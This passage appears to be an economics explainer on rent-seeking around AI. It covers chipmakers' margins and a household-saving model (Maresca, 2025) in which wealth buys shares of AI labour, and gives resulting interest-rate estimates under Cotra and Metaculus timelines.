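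In AI, companies and workers compete for suppliers' rent by becoming suppliers themselves. Amazon and Alphabet have developed their own AI chips, which lets them keep some of the margin they would otherwise pay to Nvidia. Students may spend years training for a small number of very highly paid research jobs. Suppose laboratories spend 100, of which 60 covers real costs and 40 is rent for suppliers. If others spend half of that rent trying to capture it, and their spending divides between real costs and rent in the same proportions at each further stage, real costs rise from 60 to 75 and the remaining 25 is rent.

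This second contest isn't pure waste either. A company trying to take Nvidia's customers has to design a good chip, and everyone who uses AI benefits if chips become better or cheaper.

Nvidia may already be passing more of its rent on to its suppliers. It expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter, and its commitments to buy supplies have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. Higher prices for memory and other scarce parts would lower the margin, but so might the cost of launching a new generation of chips.

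### Saving to own a share of AI

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a contest among households rather than companies. In the model, transformative AI replaces all human labour, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Richer households get control of more of it, so people who expect this have a reason to save now.

Each household's share of AI labour follows Tullock's formula, with wealth in place of spending and an exponent λ in place of r. At λ = 1, a household with 10 percent more wealth gets 10 percent more AI labour. At λ = 0, wealth makes no difference, as if the government gave every household an AI worker to replace its own labour.

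Suppose ten households each own 100 units of capital. If one saves an extra 10, its share of AI labour rises from 10 percent to 10.9 percent. If all ten do the same, each still gets 10 percent, but together they own 1,100 units of capital instead of 1,000. In Maresca's model, 10 percent more capital raises output by about 3.5 percent. Unlike a losing lobbyist, who gets nothing for the money spent, these households still own what they saved.

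The households are still worse off, because they gave up more consumption than the extra capital was worth to them. Each would prefer that everyone saved less, but none gains by saving less on its own.

Maresca calculated the effect on interest rates using two sets of forecasts for when transformative AI will arrive. One comes from Ajeya Cotra and the other from the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose forecasters put more weight on the next few years. These are the rates in the model's first year:

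| Effect of wealth on AI shares (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contest) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Interest rates rise even though people save more. Extra saving reduces what capital earns in production, because each new machine adds less than the one before, but capital now also brings a claim on future AI labour. If a machine earns 3 percent a year and the claim is worth another 7 percent, nobody will lend money for less than about 10 percent, since they could buy a machine instead.

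Most of the effect comes from having a contest at all. Raising λ from 0 to 1 adds about 7 to 13 percentage points to the one-year rate, while raising it from 1 to 4 adds only 1 to 2 more, probably because households are already saving so much by then that further cuts in consumption would hurt a great deal. At the start they save about 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. No real economy comes close to that, and most people don't plan their savings around forecasts of transformative AI, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

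Maresca also assumes that households compete for a fixed amount of AI labour, so one household can gain share only if others lose it. But people can build more data centres and run more copies of a model. If savings paid for more AI labour, each extra dollar a household saved would increase the total as well as the household's own share, and less of the saving would cancel out.
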